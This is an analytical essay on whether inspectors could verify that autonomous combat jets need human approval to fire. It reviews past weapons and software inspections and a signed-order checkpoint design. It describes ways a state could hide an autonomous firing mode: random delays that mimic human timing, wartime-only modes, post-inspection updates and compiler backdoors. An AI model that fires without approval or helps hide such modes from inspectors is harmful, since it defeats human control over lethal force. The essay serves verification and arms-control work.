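"Approval not required" is a stored setting. If it is off, the aircraft can't fire until a human approves. If it is on, the aircraft can fire at any valid track inside the zone. The airframe, radar, missile and code are the same in both cases. A jet that flies with the setting off behaves the same as a jet that doesn't have the setting.

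With full access to conventional code, an auditor could find this setting by working backwards from the release signal. The setting would be harder to find if engineers had trained a neural network to decide when to wait for approval. Finding it wouldn't prove bad intent, because designers might have included it to let testers run the aircraft without an operator, or to let the aircraft still defend itself if an enemy jammed the radio link.

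Arms control has often relied on physical differences between weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one. A software setting emits nothing comparable that an inspector could measure.

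### New software after the inspection

An inspection also becomes out of date as soon as someone loads new software. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a state could update its software after the inspectors left. It could update a whole fleet much faster than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. The study concludes that inspections will remain a weak way to verify compliance unless states can solve this problem.

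The aircraft industry is making it easier to change the software that flies a plane, for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ programme tests autonomy software on a Model 437 Vanguard, a small crewed jet that engineers modified so that software could fly it. Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight* (2026) describes a March flight in which Northrop's own software, Prism, gave full control to Shield AI's Hivemind once the jet was in the air. Hivemind flew patrol and simulated attack manoeuvres, then returned control to Prism.

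The second flight, on 15 April, lasted three hours, according to *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026). This time Prism ran the overall mission but handed particular tasks to software from two other companies, Applied Intuition and Accelint. Breaking Defense explains that the jet could switch suppliers because the flight controls run separately and didn't change. Someone watching from the ground would not have seen that three companies' software took turns deciding where the aircraft went.

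An inspector with access to the jet's storage before take-off could probably have found all three programs, because Northrop had queued them in advance. The flight shows how quickly control can pass between programs already aboard, but it doesn't show that someone can secretly send a new one to an aircraft in the air. The greater concern is that software could be changed on the ground soon after an inspection. Executives told Breaking Defense that the Vanguard can fly with new software after about a day of ground tests.

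That speed depends partly on having a pilot aboard as a backup. The executives said an uncrewed aircraft would need a longer test programme. But a state that planned to cheat could do this testing in advance, keep the approved version on the aircraft for the inspectors and load the other version later. Legitimate updates would also make the change harder to notice. Mako reports in the Lieber Institute commentary that over-the-air updates come so quickly that even a programme's own auditable records are hard to keep current. An inspector who saw that the software had changed would still need to find out whether the new version fixed a navigation bug or removed the need for human approval.

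*AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests taking cryptographic hashes of inspected code and using anti-tamper techniques to preserve it. A hash would reveal that the code had changed, but only if inspectors could trust the device that calculated it and could check it again when it mattered. Continuous monitoring might make such checks possible, but CNAS warns that it could also cause false alarms. For example, an innocent update just before a war might convince a rival that the other side was abandoning the agreement.

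### What behaviour can show

Outsiders can at least watch what an aircraft does, and the most revealing behaviour would be an attack too fast for a human to have approved. Suppose a jet communicates with its operator through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Signals take roughly a quarter of a second to travel each way between the jet and the operator. Even a simple human reaction takes about a fifth of a second, and recognising an aircraft takes longer. If the jet fired half a second after it first detected a target, the operator couldn't have seen that detection and approved the shot.

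To judge from the speed of an attack whether a human ordered it, an observer would need to know when the jet detected the target, what links it was using and whether the operator had seen the target earlier through another sensor. With a direct radio link, the signal's travel time is negligible, so only an attack too fast for a human to have reacted would be conclusive. The operator might also have approved attacks on anything in a certain area in advance. The air force could then truthfully say that a human had authorised the attack, even though the software chose the target.

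A slow attack does not prove that a human is in control, because programmers could add a random delay of ten to thirty seconds before each shot to make the timing look human. The state would lose the advantage of speed, but the aircraft could still fight without a radio link and with few operators.

Watching more flights helps only if the autonomous mode sometimes appears in them. Suppose the mode is active in a fraction p of flights, each flight is independent of the others, and the observer always recognises the mode. The chance that N observed flights all miss it is

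(1 − p)^N

If an AI control mode is active in 1% of flights, the chance that an observer misses it in 100 flights is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An observer who saw nothing suspicious in those flights would have little reason to be confident that the mode doesn't exist. They would need to watch 299 flights to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The mode is also difficult to recognise. If the observer noticed it in only one of every ten flights in which it was active, the chance of missing it in 100 flights would rise to about 90%.

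A state could also reserve the mode for war. Then p is zero in peacetime, and (1 − 0)^N equals 1 however large N is, so observing even ten thousand peacetime flights would provide no evidence about that mode. The earlier calculation for failure-free flight hours had a similar form, but it assumed a constant failure rate, whereas a government can choose when to switch a mode on and may know when others are watching.

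### Radio links, operators and test programmes

Radio traffic offers some clues. A steady stream of video from an aircraft suggests that someone may be watching, while a jet that keeps finding and attacking new targets after an enemy has jammed all its links is probably choosing them itself. But modern military links are encrypted and can be hard to detect, and an aircraft may send video to analysts who have no control over its weapons. An aircraft's design also offers only limited clues. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that an aircraft with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator was probably meant to operate autonomously, but that having either one doesn't rule out an autonomous mode.

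*The number of operators* shows how much work the software must be doing. Suppose one person supervises ten aircraft and each proposes a target every minute. Even without breaks, the operator has an average of six seconds to judge each proposal. If outsiders could count the attacks and the operators in a real battle, they might conclude that nobody could have considered each target properly. The ratio of aircraft to operators is much less informative in peacetime, since one person can supervise many aircraft that fly themselves and rarely need a weapons decision. Outsiders also may not be able to see the operators, who could be inside a building or another aircraft.

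*Test programmes* are more promising because they can provide evidence before a war. Gubrud and Altmann argued that powerful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would find hard to conceal. This is a good answer to the concern that an autonomous mode might never appear in peacetime, since commanders would take a serious risk by relying on untested software.

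But much of this testing can happen in the open without revealing whether a human must approve an attack. The 27 intercepts the X-62 flew in April 2026 were useful practice for attacks with or without human approval. Engineers can also test the decision to fire in simulation or in shadow mode. In shadow mode, the software records when it would have fired while a human makes the real decision, and engineers compare the two afterwards. An outside observer would see only a normal flight under human control.

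Outsiders can therefore learn from large test programmes that a state is developing aircraft able to find and intercept targets by themselves. The US Air Force has already announced this about the CCA. It is much harder to tell from the tests whether the aircraft would need permission to fire in a war. But a force that planned to attack with hundreds of aircraft and few operators would probably have to train people for it, and the plan would be more likely to leak as more people learned of it.

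### Test the capability or its use?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, described arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. The commission saw no feasible way for states to show each other whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would be unlikely to allow this because of the danger to their own systems.

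The commission also opposed a ban because states hadn't agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and because it expected Russian or Chinese promises to be empty. Its technical argument doesn't depend on those reasons, and Gubrud and Altmann, who supported a ban, had already accepted its main premise. They called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would consider the attempt far too intrusive.

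One proposal is to check how states use weapons instead of what the weapons can do. Gubrud argued that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons "as such", but possible to verify that an accountable human made the decision in each use of force. Inspectors would investigate a suspicious attack and ask the state for evidence, such as tamper-proof records, that a human had selected the target and ordered the shot. They wouldn't need to know whether the aircraft had a hidden autonomous setting.

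NSCAI recommended research into a similar approach, using records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check if they suspected a violation. It also left room for agreements on specific technologies if these became verifiable. The commission urged the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify this promise, but the commission thought it might still reduce the incentive to build dangerous systems.

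Governments decide partly on political grounds how much verification is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but science didn't determine either number. Each government had decided how much uncertainty it could tolerate. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

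New technology since 2021 hasn't resolved the commission's objection. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI still has no equivalent of the physical measurements used to verify nuclear treaties, and that efforts to interpret neural networks haven't produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Their main concern is predicting harmful behaviour, which is harder than establishing whether a human approved a particular shot. A test of how the AI was used could therefore succeed even if nobody learned to interpret the network that flew the aircraft.

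But such a test gives no warning. A state could comply for years, switch off the approval requirement on the first day of a war and refuse to cooperate with investigators afterwards. Evidence after the event may be enough for people who mainly want someone to answer for an unlawful attack, but it offers much less to a rival that fears a surprise attack by hundreds of autonomous jets. Gubrud and Altmann accepted a version of this limit. They considered their measures sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic military targets", but wrote that strategic threats might need stronger ones.

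## What has happened when someone needed to inspect secret software or a secret weapon?

There is no public record of an outsider inspecting a combat aircraft to find out whether a human must approve its attacks. Inspectors have faced similar problems with other secret equipment, with widely varying results. Some failed even with a friendly supplier, while American and Russian inspectors, who had reason to distrust each other, sometimes got a clear answer by looking at a piece of metal.

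### Eight helicopters in storage

In 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters from Boeing. Eight were to be the Mk3, an enhanced version for special forces with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The new displays wouldn't fit into the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry couldn't afford one, so the Mk3 got a mix of old analogue instruments and new digital displays.

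British standards required an analysis of the software behind those displays, using its code and documentation, but the contract didn't ask for this. According to the National Audit Office (2004), which checks government spending for Parliament, officials had assumed they could argue that the British avionics were safe because they were based on the Dutch avionics, which were safe. But no other Chinook had this hybrid cockpit, so the Dutch evidence didn't cover it.

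Boeing delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001 and met the contract, in some respects exceeding it. But the ministry couldn't show that the flight instruments met its standards, so pilots could fly the Mk3 only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and when they could see well enough to fly without the displays. These restrictions ruled out everything except limited flight trials.

One avionics supplier later offered access to some of the software data. The auditors warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the older software didn't suit the techniques engineers use to confirm that a design is robust. The ministry was asking for the kind of evidence that civil developers produce during development, which is hard to produce afterwards even when the owner is willing to help.

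The ministry spent years on a project called Fix to Field, then cancelled it in March 2007 because it needed more helicopters in Afghanistan. It decided to convert the eight aircraft to the simpler standard of the Chinooks it already flew. The National Audit Office's *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* put the total cost at about £422 million, up from the £259 million the ministry originally expected to pay. In the meantime, special forces crews flew older Chinooks with a bolt-on night-vision package that made them harder to fly. UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) quotes Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, blaming the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft with no guarantee that the ministry could see the source code.

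Nobody suspected Boeing of hiding anything. The ministry could probably have made access a condition of the sale in 1995, but it accepted the helicopters before it discovered the problem. After that, it could only keep them on the ground, which a treaty inspector would have no power to do.

### The F-35 and the supposed kill switch

Britain tried to negotiate earlier over the F-35, an American stealth fighter it was helping to pay for. In July 2006, American and British officials signed a statement of principles meant to give Britain "operational sovereignty" over its own jets. But in November 2009, an official of the F-35 programme told Reuters that the United States would keep the source code to itself. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009) quotes him as saying that this "includes everybody", which covers all eight countries that had helped finance the jet. *US Guards JSF Crown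 Jewels* (2009) reports that he added, "Nobody's happy with it completely", though he thought the partners understood.

Washington offered partners help with reprogramming instead. Before a mission, crews load an F-35 with mission data files, which include information about enemy air defences. Allied personnel help prepare these files at laboratories in the United States. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* describes one laboratory where 40 British and 20 Australian military staff work alongside 30 Americans, and another where 15 Italians and Norwegians work with 35 Americans. US citizens must perform certain functions, and the countries that pay for the work may not run independent tests outside the continental United States. (DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026) reports that the Air Force gave the job to a new squadron in May 2026.) An ally can therefore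 help write the data the software uses without being able to read the software.

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s by remote control. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) collected the official replies in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Belgium's chief of defence said, "We have no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence department said more firmly that it was not possible. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch".

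The denials may well be true, and Trevithick and Rogoway found no evidence of such a switch. But a buyer without the source code couldn't have confirmed the denials by inspection. The Belgian wording fits what a buyer can know. Flying experience doesn't help much either. F-35s had recently passed a million flight hours, according to Lockheed Martin, but nobody would have sent a disabling command on an ordinary flight.

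The argument moved on to what buyers could check without inspecting the code. Many of the F-35's electronic boxes are sealed, and owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. Mission data passes through a network that depends on American facilities. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025), said that F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. The United States could therefore slowly cripple an ally's fleet by stopping support.

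Israel has more independence than the other buyers because it negotiated the right to operate outside the logistics network, install its own software and do heavy maintenance itself. Access seems to depend at least as much on bargaining as on technology, although adding Israeli software to the jet is not the same as reading the American code.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that the F-35's software could be "jailbroken", or altered without American permission. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) called this unverifiable from the outside. Tuinman had an interest in reassuring Dutch voters, and the Americans have reason not to discuss whether he was right.

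Second-hand evidence has also become scarcer. The GAO, Congress's auditor, had published a review of the F-35 every year for more than two decades. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had blocked the latest one by marking it "Controlled Unclassified Information", a label for material that isn't secret but has restricted distribution. The previous review had disclosed that all 110 jets delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. The blocked review probably contained little about source code. Britain flies the F-35, but a British minister told Parliament in September that his department hadn't seen the review (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*).

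### Huawei: the code on the desk and the code in the network

Britain got far more access to the software of Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment British telephone networks used. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* describes the centre as belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary. The centre's engineers held the source code for Huawei products and looked for weaknesses, while a board with government members reported on the work. Ernst & Young, a private auditor, checked that the centre operated independently of its owner, according to Data Center Dynamics' *HCSEC*.

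The engineers could read the source code, but British networks ran binaries, the machine code a compiler produces from source code. A clean review of the source would not show that the installed binary was safe if Huawei had built it from different code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore wanted to show "equivalence between the binary installed in UK networks" and one built from the code in Banbury, according to the 2018 report quoted in IT Pro's *UK gov*.

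The centre couldn't do this routinely. In 2018 it was working on four products with faulty build processes. Engineers had corrected one, but the corrected version was not yet in use. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found no material progress and again offered only limited assurance. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) lists some causes. Huawei built software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that were not clean, installed unnecessary or duplicate tools on them, and managed its source code poorly across teams.

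The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) recorded limited progress. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), published when the centre had been open for ten years, was more positive about matching binaries but found no overall improvement in software quality.

The NCSC said it didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Sloppy engineering had left the inspectors as uncertain as deliberate deception would have, because they couldn't tell the two apart from a failed match alone. New American sanctions, rather than a discovery in Banbury, were the immediate reason for Britain's decision in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The sanctions would have forced Huawei to redesign its products around different chips.

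### Why two builds of the same program differ

The same source code can compile to different files, so someone who has the code can't always check an installed program by compiling the code and comparing the two. Compilers and the tools around them often add details that have nothing to do with what the program does, such as the date, the name of the folder that held the source files, or a list of files in whatever order the computer found them. The result also depends on the version of the compiler, which is why civil developers have to control it.

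A comparison tool could report thousands of differences between two programs that behave identically. Suppose engineers build a program in a folder called "build1", and inspectors rebuild it in one called "build10". If the compiler stores the folder name in the program, the inspectors' file is one character longer. Everything after the name may shift by one position, and every instruction that refers to something past that point may need a new address.

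Inspectors can't ignore small differences. On the processors in most desktop computers, changing one byte from 74 to 75 (in hexadecimal) turns "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal". In a weapon's software, that could reverse the check for human approval. So someone has to explain every difference or remove its cause.

To remove the causes, programmers use a fixed date, sort the files, record the exact version of every tool and build on a clean machine. They call the result a *reproducible build*. Volunteers on Debian, a free operating system, have achieved this for most of its many thousands of programs, so it is feasible, but it took years even for people who wanted to succeed.

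Even an exact match between the rebuilt program and the installed one doesn't rule out a back door added by the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that inserted a back door when it compiled the login program. It also inserted the code for doing this into any new copy of itself, so the source code of both programs could look clean. Inspectors who rebuilt a program with the developer's compiler might therefore reproduce a back door. They would also need to extract the installed binary from the equipment, and a rigged device could output the approved file while running another.

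Neural networks are easier to check in one respect, because the weights are a file of numbers and an inspector can compare two copies byte by byte without retraining anything. Repeating the training to show where the weights came from is harder, because computers round their results and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Over billions of additions, two runs of the same training can end with different weights.

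Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors face the same central problem under almost any rule about AI. They must identify which models, data and code a state really used before they can test them.

### Bombers with a missing connector

Treaty inspectors had less access than the engineers in Banbury but sometimes got better answers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, in 2010. Both treaties limited heavy bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. The US Air Force had taken the B-1B bomber off nuclear duty in the 1990s, but the aircraft still counted as nuclear until the Air Force changed it physically. The Air Force's fact sheet on the B-1B describes two changes:

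1. Workers welded a metal sleeve into an attachment point for the pylons that would have carried nuclear cruise missiles. The pylons no longer fitted.
2. They removed two cable connectors in each weapons bay that only nuclear weapons used. The signal that prepares a nuclear weapon for arming could no longer reach one.

The work ran from 2007 to early 2011. A Russian inspector could see the sleeve and the empty places where the connectors had been, and didn't need to see the radar, the jamming equipment or any code.

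Missile inspections used covers in a similar way. Inspectors wanted to count the warheads on a missile, but the shape of a warhead is secret, so the treaties let the owner cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. This required some goodwill from the owner. In 2005 the US State Department complained that certain Russian covers, and the way the Russians fitted them, had made it hard to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it.

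A physical change doesn't guarantee agreement either. To meet the limits of New START, the United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers and disabled four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia's foreign ministry said it couldn't confirm that these bombers and tubes were incapable of nuclear use. Russian officials argued that American crews could reverse the changes, and the United States replied that its procedures met the treaty's requirements. Both sides had seen the same hardware, but they disagreed about how much work it would take to undo the conversion and how much reversibility the treaty allowed. Russia's complaint did not include the B-1B.

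Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. The failure was political. The methods for inspecting bombers still work, but neither country is now obliged to let the other use them.

### Agreeing on what to measure

To verify limits on performance, inspectors needed measurements rather than confirmation that a part was missing. During a test flight, a long-range missile radios data such as its acceleration to the ground. START required both sides to broadcast this data, called *telemetry*, and restricted its encryption. After test flights, each side also had to give the other its recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

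As a simplified example, suppose a missile's last stage pushes with a force of 30,000 newtons and accelerates at 10 metres per second squared. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the stage and its load have a mass of 3,000 kilograms. If the stage then releases an object and its acceleration jumps to 11, the remaining mass is about 2,730 kilograms, so the object had a mass of about 270 kilograms. Analysts could count such jumps to estimate how many warheads a missile was able to release, and use the size of each jump to estimate how heavy each warhead was.

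The recordings were hard to fake because the other side could compare them with what its own radars and receivers had picked up. The testing country also needed accurate data to find out whether its missile worked. New START reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year for each side. The treaty's limits didn't depend on the data, and the exchange had become mainly a way to reassure the other side.

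Inspections under the Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, came closer to inspecting a system with software. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory with cameras of limited resolution. For ordinary photography, the limit was 30 centimetres on the ground, enough to recognise a tank but not to see its finer details.

Members checked a camera's resolution together before they certified an aircraft. They flew the aircraft over striped panels on the ground, and experts from several countries examined the pictures to find the narrowest stripes they could still tell apart, so nobody had to know how the camera worked inside. Resolution gets worse roughly in proportion to height, so a camera that could separate 20-centimetre stripes from 2,000 metres would reach the 30-centimetre limit at about 3,000 metres, and the crew wasn't allowed to use it any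 lower. Before each mission, the country about to be observed could inspect the aircraft to confirm that it carried the certified equipment.

This was convincing for film cameras, because the lens and the film limit how much detail a picture can show. Digital cameras are harder to judge, because software may sharpen or blur the picture. In 2016 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress he was worried about how much Russia could learn by processing digital images after a flight.

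In September 2018, Russia presented its Tu-214ON, an observation aircraft with digital sensors, to experts from more than 20 countries. The American delegation at first refused to sign the certification, but the United States signed later that month. The delegation gave no detailed public explanation for refusing, so we can't tell whether the Americans had found a technical problem, suspected one or wanted leverage in a wider dispute over Open Skies flights. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021.

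### A machine that answers only yes or no

Sometimes the measurement itself would reveal the secret. A nuclear warhead gives off gamma rays, and their energies show what it contains. But a full record of them could also tell a physicist a good deal about how the warhead is built. Researchers have therefore designed *information barriers*, which sit between the detector and the inspector and work roughly like this:

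1. The owner places a closed container next to a detector.
2. The detector records the radiation, but nobody sees the record.
3. A small computer compares the record with agreed thresholds. For example, it may check that plutonium is present, that it is of the grade used in weapons, and that there is at least a certain amount of it.
4. A green or red light comes on, and the computer erases the data.

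The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this kind of equipment between 1996 and 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Britain and Norway later built a simple version and tested it in joint exercises. No treaty has yet relied on such equipment.

The main difficulty is that both sides have to trust the box. The side with the secret fears that the box might leak it, and the inspector fears that the green light might come on no matter what is in the container. The inspector can't take the box home afterwards to check it, because it may have stored secret information.

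One answer is to choose at random. Suppose the owner supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine away to dismantle. If the owner has rigged two or more, a good enough examination will find at least one of them. If only one is rigged, the cheating succeeds only if the inspector happens to pick that box for the measurement, which has a 10% chance of happening.

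Another answer is to use very simple electronics. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, few enough for experts to examine each one. A modern processor has billions, too many for either side to check. The 6502 was also designed and sold long before anyone could have planned to cheat in this kind of inspection.

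Daley argues that any monitoring of AI would need a similar property, which he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and then verify what the inspectors collected and kept. He points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that these methods would work against a determined state.

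### What would carry over to a combat jet

Treaty inspections gave clear answers only when the forbidden function needed its own hardware or the parties had agreed on a quantity they could measure without learning much else.

Nuclear weapons on the B-1B used their own connectors, so workers could remove the connectors and leave a useful conventional bomber. Autonomous attack usually has no separate hardware to remove. In an uncrewed jet, the operator's approval arrives by radio, passes through a computer and continues to the missile as an electrical signal. If the computer fires without approval, it sends the same signal down the same wire, so removing the wire would stop both kinds of attack. A state could therefore prove that a reconnaissance drone was unarmed in much the same way as the Americans proved that the B-1B was no longer nuclear, but the method doesn't work for an aircraft that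 is supposed to shoot after a human approves. It might work if engineers gave the approval a separate circuit between the computer and the weapon, because inspectors could then examine that circuit.

Reversibility would also be a much bigger problem with a stored setting. Russia objected to conversions that American crews could have undone only by working on each bomber or submarine, whereas a setting takes seconds to change. A government that rejected the B-52H conversions seems very unlikely to accept one.

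Measurements stay valid after an inspection when physics sets the limit. Inspectors could measure how far a jet flies or how many missiles it holds, and no hidden setting could later push the jet past its physical limits. A demonstration that a jet waits for approval is more like the test of a digital camera. Software could blur the camera's pictures while the experts were watching, and it could make a jet wait for an operator during the demonstration but not in a war.

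An information barrier for software is perhaps the most promising idea of this kind. The inspected state would feed its secret source code into a sealed computer. A program that both sides had accepted would then search the code for any route to the release signal that bypassed human approval, and the computer would show only a green or red light. Whether such a route exists is a well-defined question for conventional code, though the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as approval, for instance whether an order to attack anything in a certain area would qualify. If a neural network made the decision to fire, there would be no list of routes to search.

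They would then have to show that the code in the sealed computer was the code in the aircraft, which is the same problem the Banbury engineers had. The Banbury centre had ten years to work on it, a fixed set of products and a supplier that wanted to keep selling them, whereas an air force would have hundreds of jets, frequent updates and no commercial reason to help.

Baker and colleagues describe some monitoring methods that might narrow this gap, but they designed them for data centres that run thousands of AI chips for months. Their scheme includes sensors that measure a building's electricity use and devices that intercept data passing between chips. These would be hard to install in an aircraft's small computer. Security features inside the chip would suit an aircraft better. One of these, secure boot, prevents a chip from starting any software that lacks an approved digital signature.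 However, the inspectors would have to trust hardware from a supplier that the inspected government had chosen. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These would work equally well for an air base, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Any such inspection would need long preparation. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, many of which later became part of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Autonomy software for combat jets is already flying, and its developers are now deciding how to structure the code, which records to keep and whether anyone will be able to rebuild it exactly. If governments agree on inspections only after the aircraft are in service, inspectors may be allowed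 to read the software but find, as the British did with the Chinook, that they can't check it because of how it was written.

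## Could inspectors examine only part of the aircraft?

To find out whether software can fire a missile by itself, inspectors need to know what can send the release signal, not how the radar works or how the jet plans an intercept. On this basis, Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed in a 2021 paper for CSET that a state open the few subsystems that matter to the rule and keep the rest of the aircraft secret. No air force is known to have built a jet this way, and adapting an existing one would be hard.

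### Verification zones, quarantine zones and checkpoints

Gubrud and others had assumed that inspectors would need all of a weapon's software, since any part they hadn't seen might hide a program that controlled the rest. Mittelsteadt replies that a drone has subsystems for sensing, navigation, communications, targeting and firing, and that many of them run their own code. An AI program in one subsystem can fire a weapon only if its command reaches the subsystem that releases weapons.

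He therefore sorts the subsystems into two kinds of zone:

- *Verification zones* contain whatever AI must not control. Inspectors may read the code, examine the hardware and trace where each instruction comes from.
- *Quarantine zones* contain everything else. Inspectors don't look inside, and they assume that AI is there even if it isn't.

Under this assumption, inspectors don't have to prove that a secret program contains no AI or argue about what counts as AI, and the owner doesn't have to say which subsystems use it. Inspectors only have to check whether a forbidden command can pass from a closed zone into an open one.

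Mittelsteadt gives the example of a military drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The fuel system is irrelevant to this rule, so it stays closed to inspectors. The weapons subsystem is open, and inspectors first check that it contains no AI, then trace its inputs. They can confirm that the drone complies if instructions to fire can come only from an open subsystem that passes on a human's orders, but not if any can come from a closed one.

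The simplest way to separate two zones is to leave them unconnected, but a weapon needs some data from the rest of the aircraft. Mittelsteadt proposes a *checkpoint*, a short program that screens every instruction entering the open zone and accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. One version, which he calls a "centaur checkpoint", would let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block it from sending a command to fire.

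Mittelsteadt puts the operating system, the program that runs all the others, in quarantine because states would guard it closely. But an operating system can normally change the memory of any program it runs, so a closed one could alter an open checkpoint on the same computer. The quarantine can work only if the checkpoint has its own processor or runs on a very small operating system that inspectors can also examine.

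There is some evidence that software can keep the parts of an aircraft's computer separate. In the 2010s, a DARPA programme rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter around seL4, a small operating system core that computer scientists had mathematically proved to match its specification. Professional hackers were given full control of the part of the computer that handled the camera, but they couldn't reach the critical software. However, the system's owner wanted it to be secure, and the proof assumes that the hardware works as specified.

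Mittelsteadt concedes that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide like this, that a checkpoint may slow them down, and that openness could help hackers. Designers would also have to avoid putting secret technology in the open zone. He expects states to introduce such designs gradually, as they develop new weapons.

### A checkpoint for a combat jet

In a jet like the CCA, the mission autonomy could stay closed while the weapons release was open. The following design is an illustration, since no public document describes one like it for the CCA:

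1. The mission autonomy proposes a target and sends its track to the operator's console.
2. The operator approves. The console writes an order, such as "one missile, track 14, this position, valid for 30 seconds", and adds a *digital signature*.
3. The order travels back through the jet's closed radio and computers. They can delay or lose it, but any change to the order makes the signature invalid.
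4. The checkpoint checks the signature, the time limit and the position, and confirms that nobody has used the order before.
5. If everything matches, the checkpoint connects power to the release mechanism.

A digital signature uses a pair of matched numbers called keys, one private and one public. The console uses its private key to calculate the signature from the text of the order. The checkpoint uses the public key to check that the signature matches the order. Someone who has only the public key can't produce a valid signature in any realistic amount of time, so the closed software can request permission but can't forge it.

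Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks that prevent their use without a code. Letting a rival examine such a lock would be new.

This design would also give a precise meaning to "pilot-defined parameters", the phrase in the Air Force's account of its live-fire tests. A signature on an order covering "any aircraft in this area for the next hour" is mathematically as valid as one on an order covering a single track. A treaty would therefore have to specify the broadest order the checkpoint may accept, and inspectors could read that limit in the code.

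The time limit matters because an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers nine kilometres in 30 seconds. If the checkpoint allows for that much movement, the closed software could swap the approved aircraft for another nearby. A five-second limit reduces the distance to 1.5 kilometres, but a brief interruption of the radio link could then block a legitimate shot.

This design has a large advantage over inspecting all the software, because the state could update the closed part as often as it liked. Open Arsenal advertises A-GRA as a way to send new behaviours and tactics to an entire uncrewed fleet at once. Such an update wouldn't require a new inspection as long as the checkpoint and everything beyond it stayed the same.

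### What the inspectors would have to check

The open part is small, but inspectors would have to examine it very thoroughly:

- *Wiring.* Every line that can power or command the release mechanism has to start at the checkpoint. On a jet that carries its missiles internally, such as the Vengeance that Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, describes, they would have to follow the lines into the weapons bay.
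- *Checkpoint code.* It should be short enough to read in full. Engineers could also try to prove that no sequence of messages opens the gate without a valid signature.
- *Keys.* Inspectors need to know who can sign an order, and whether anyone can give the checkpoint a new public key.
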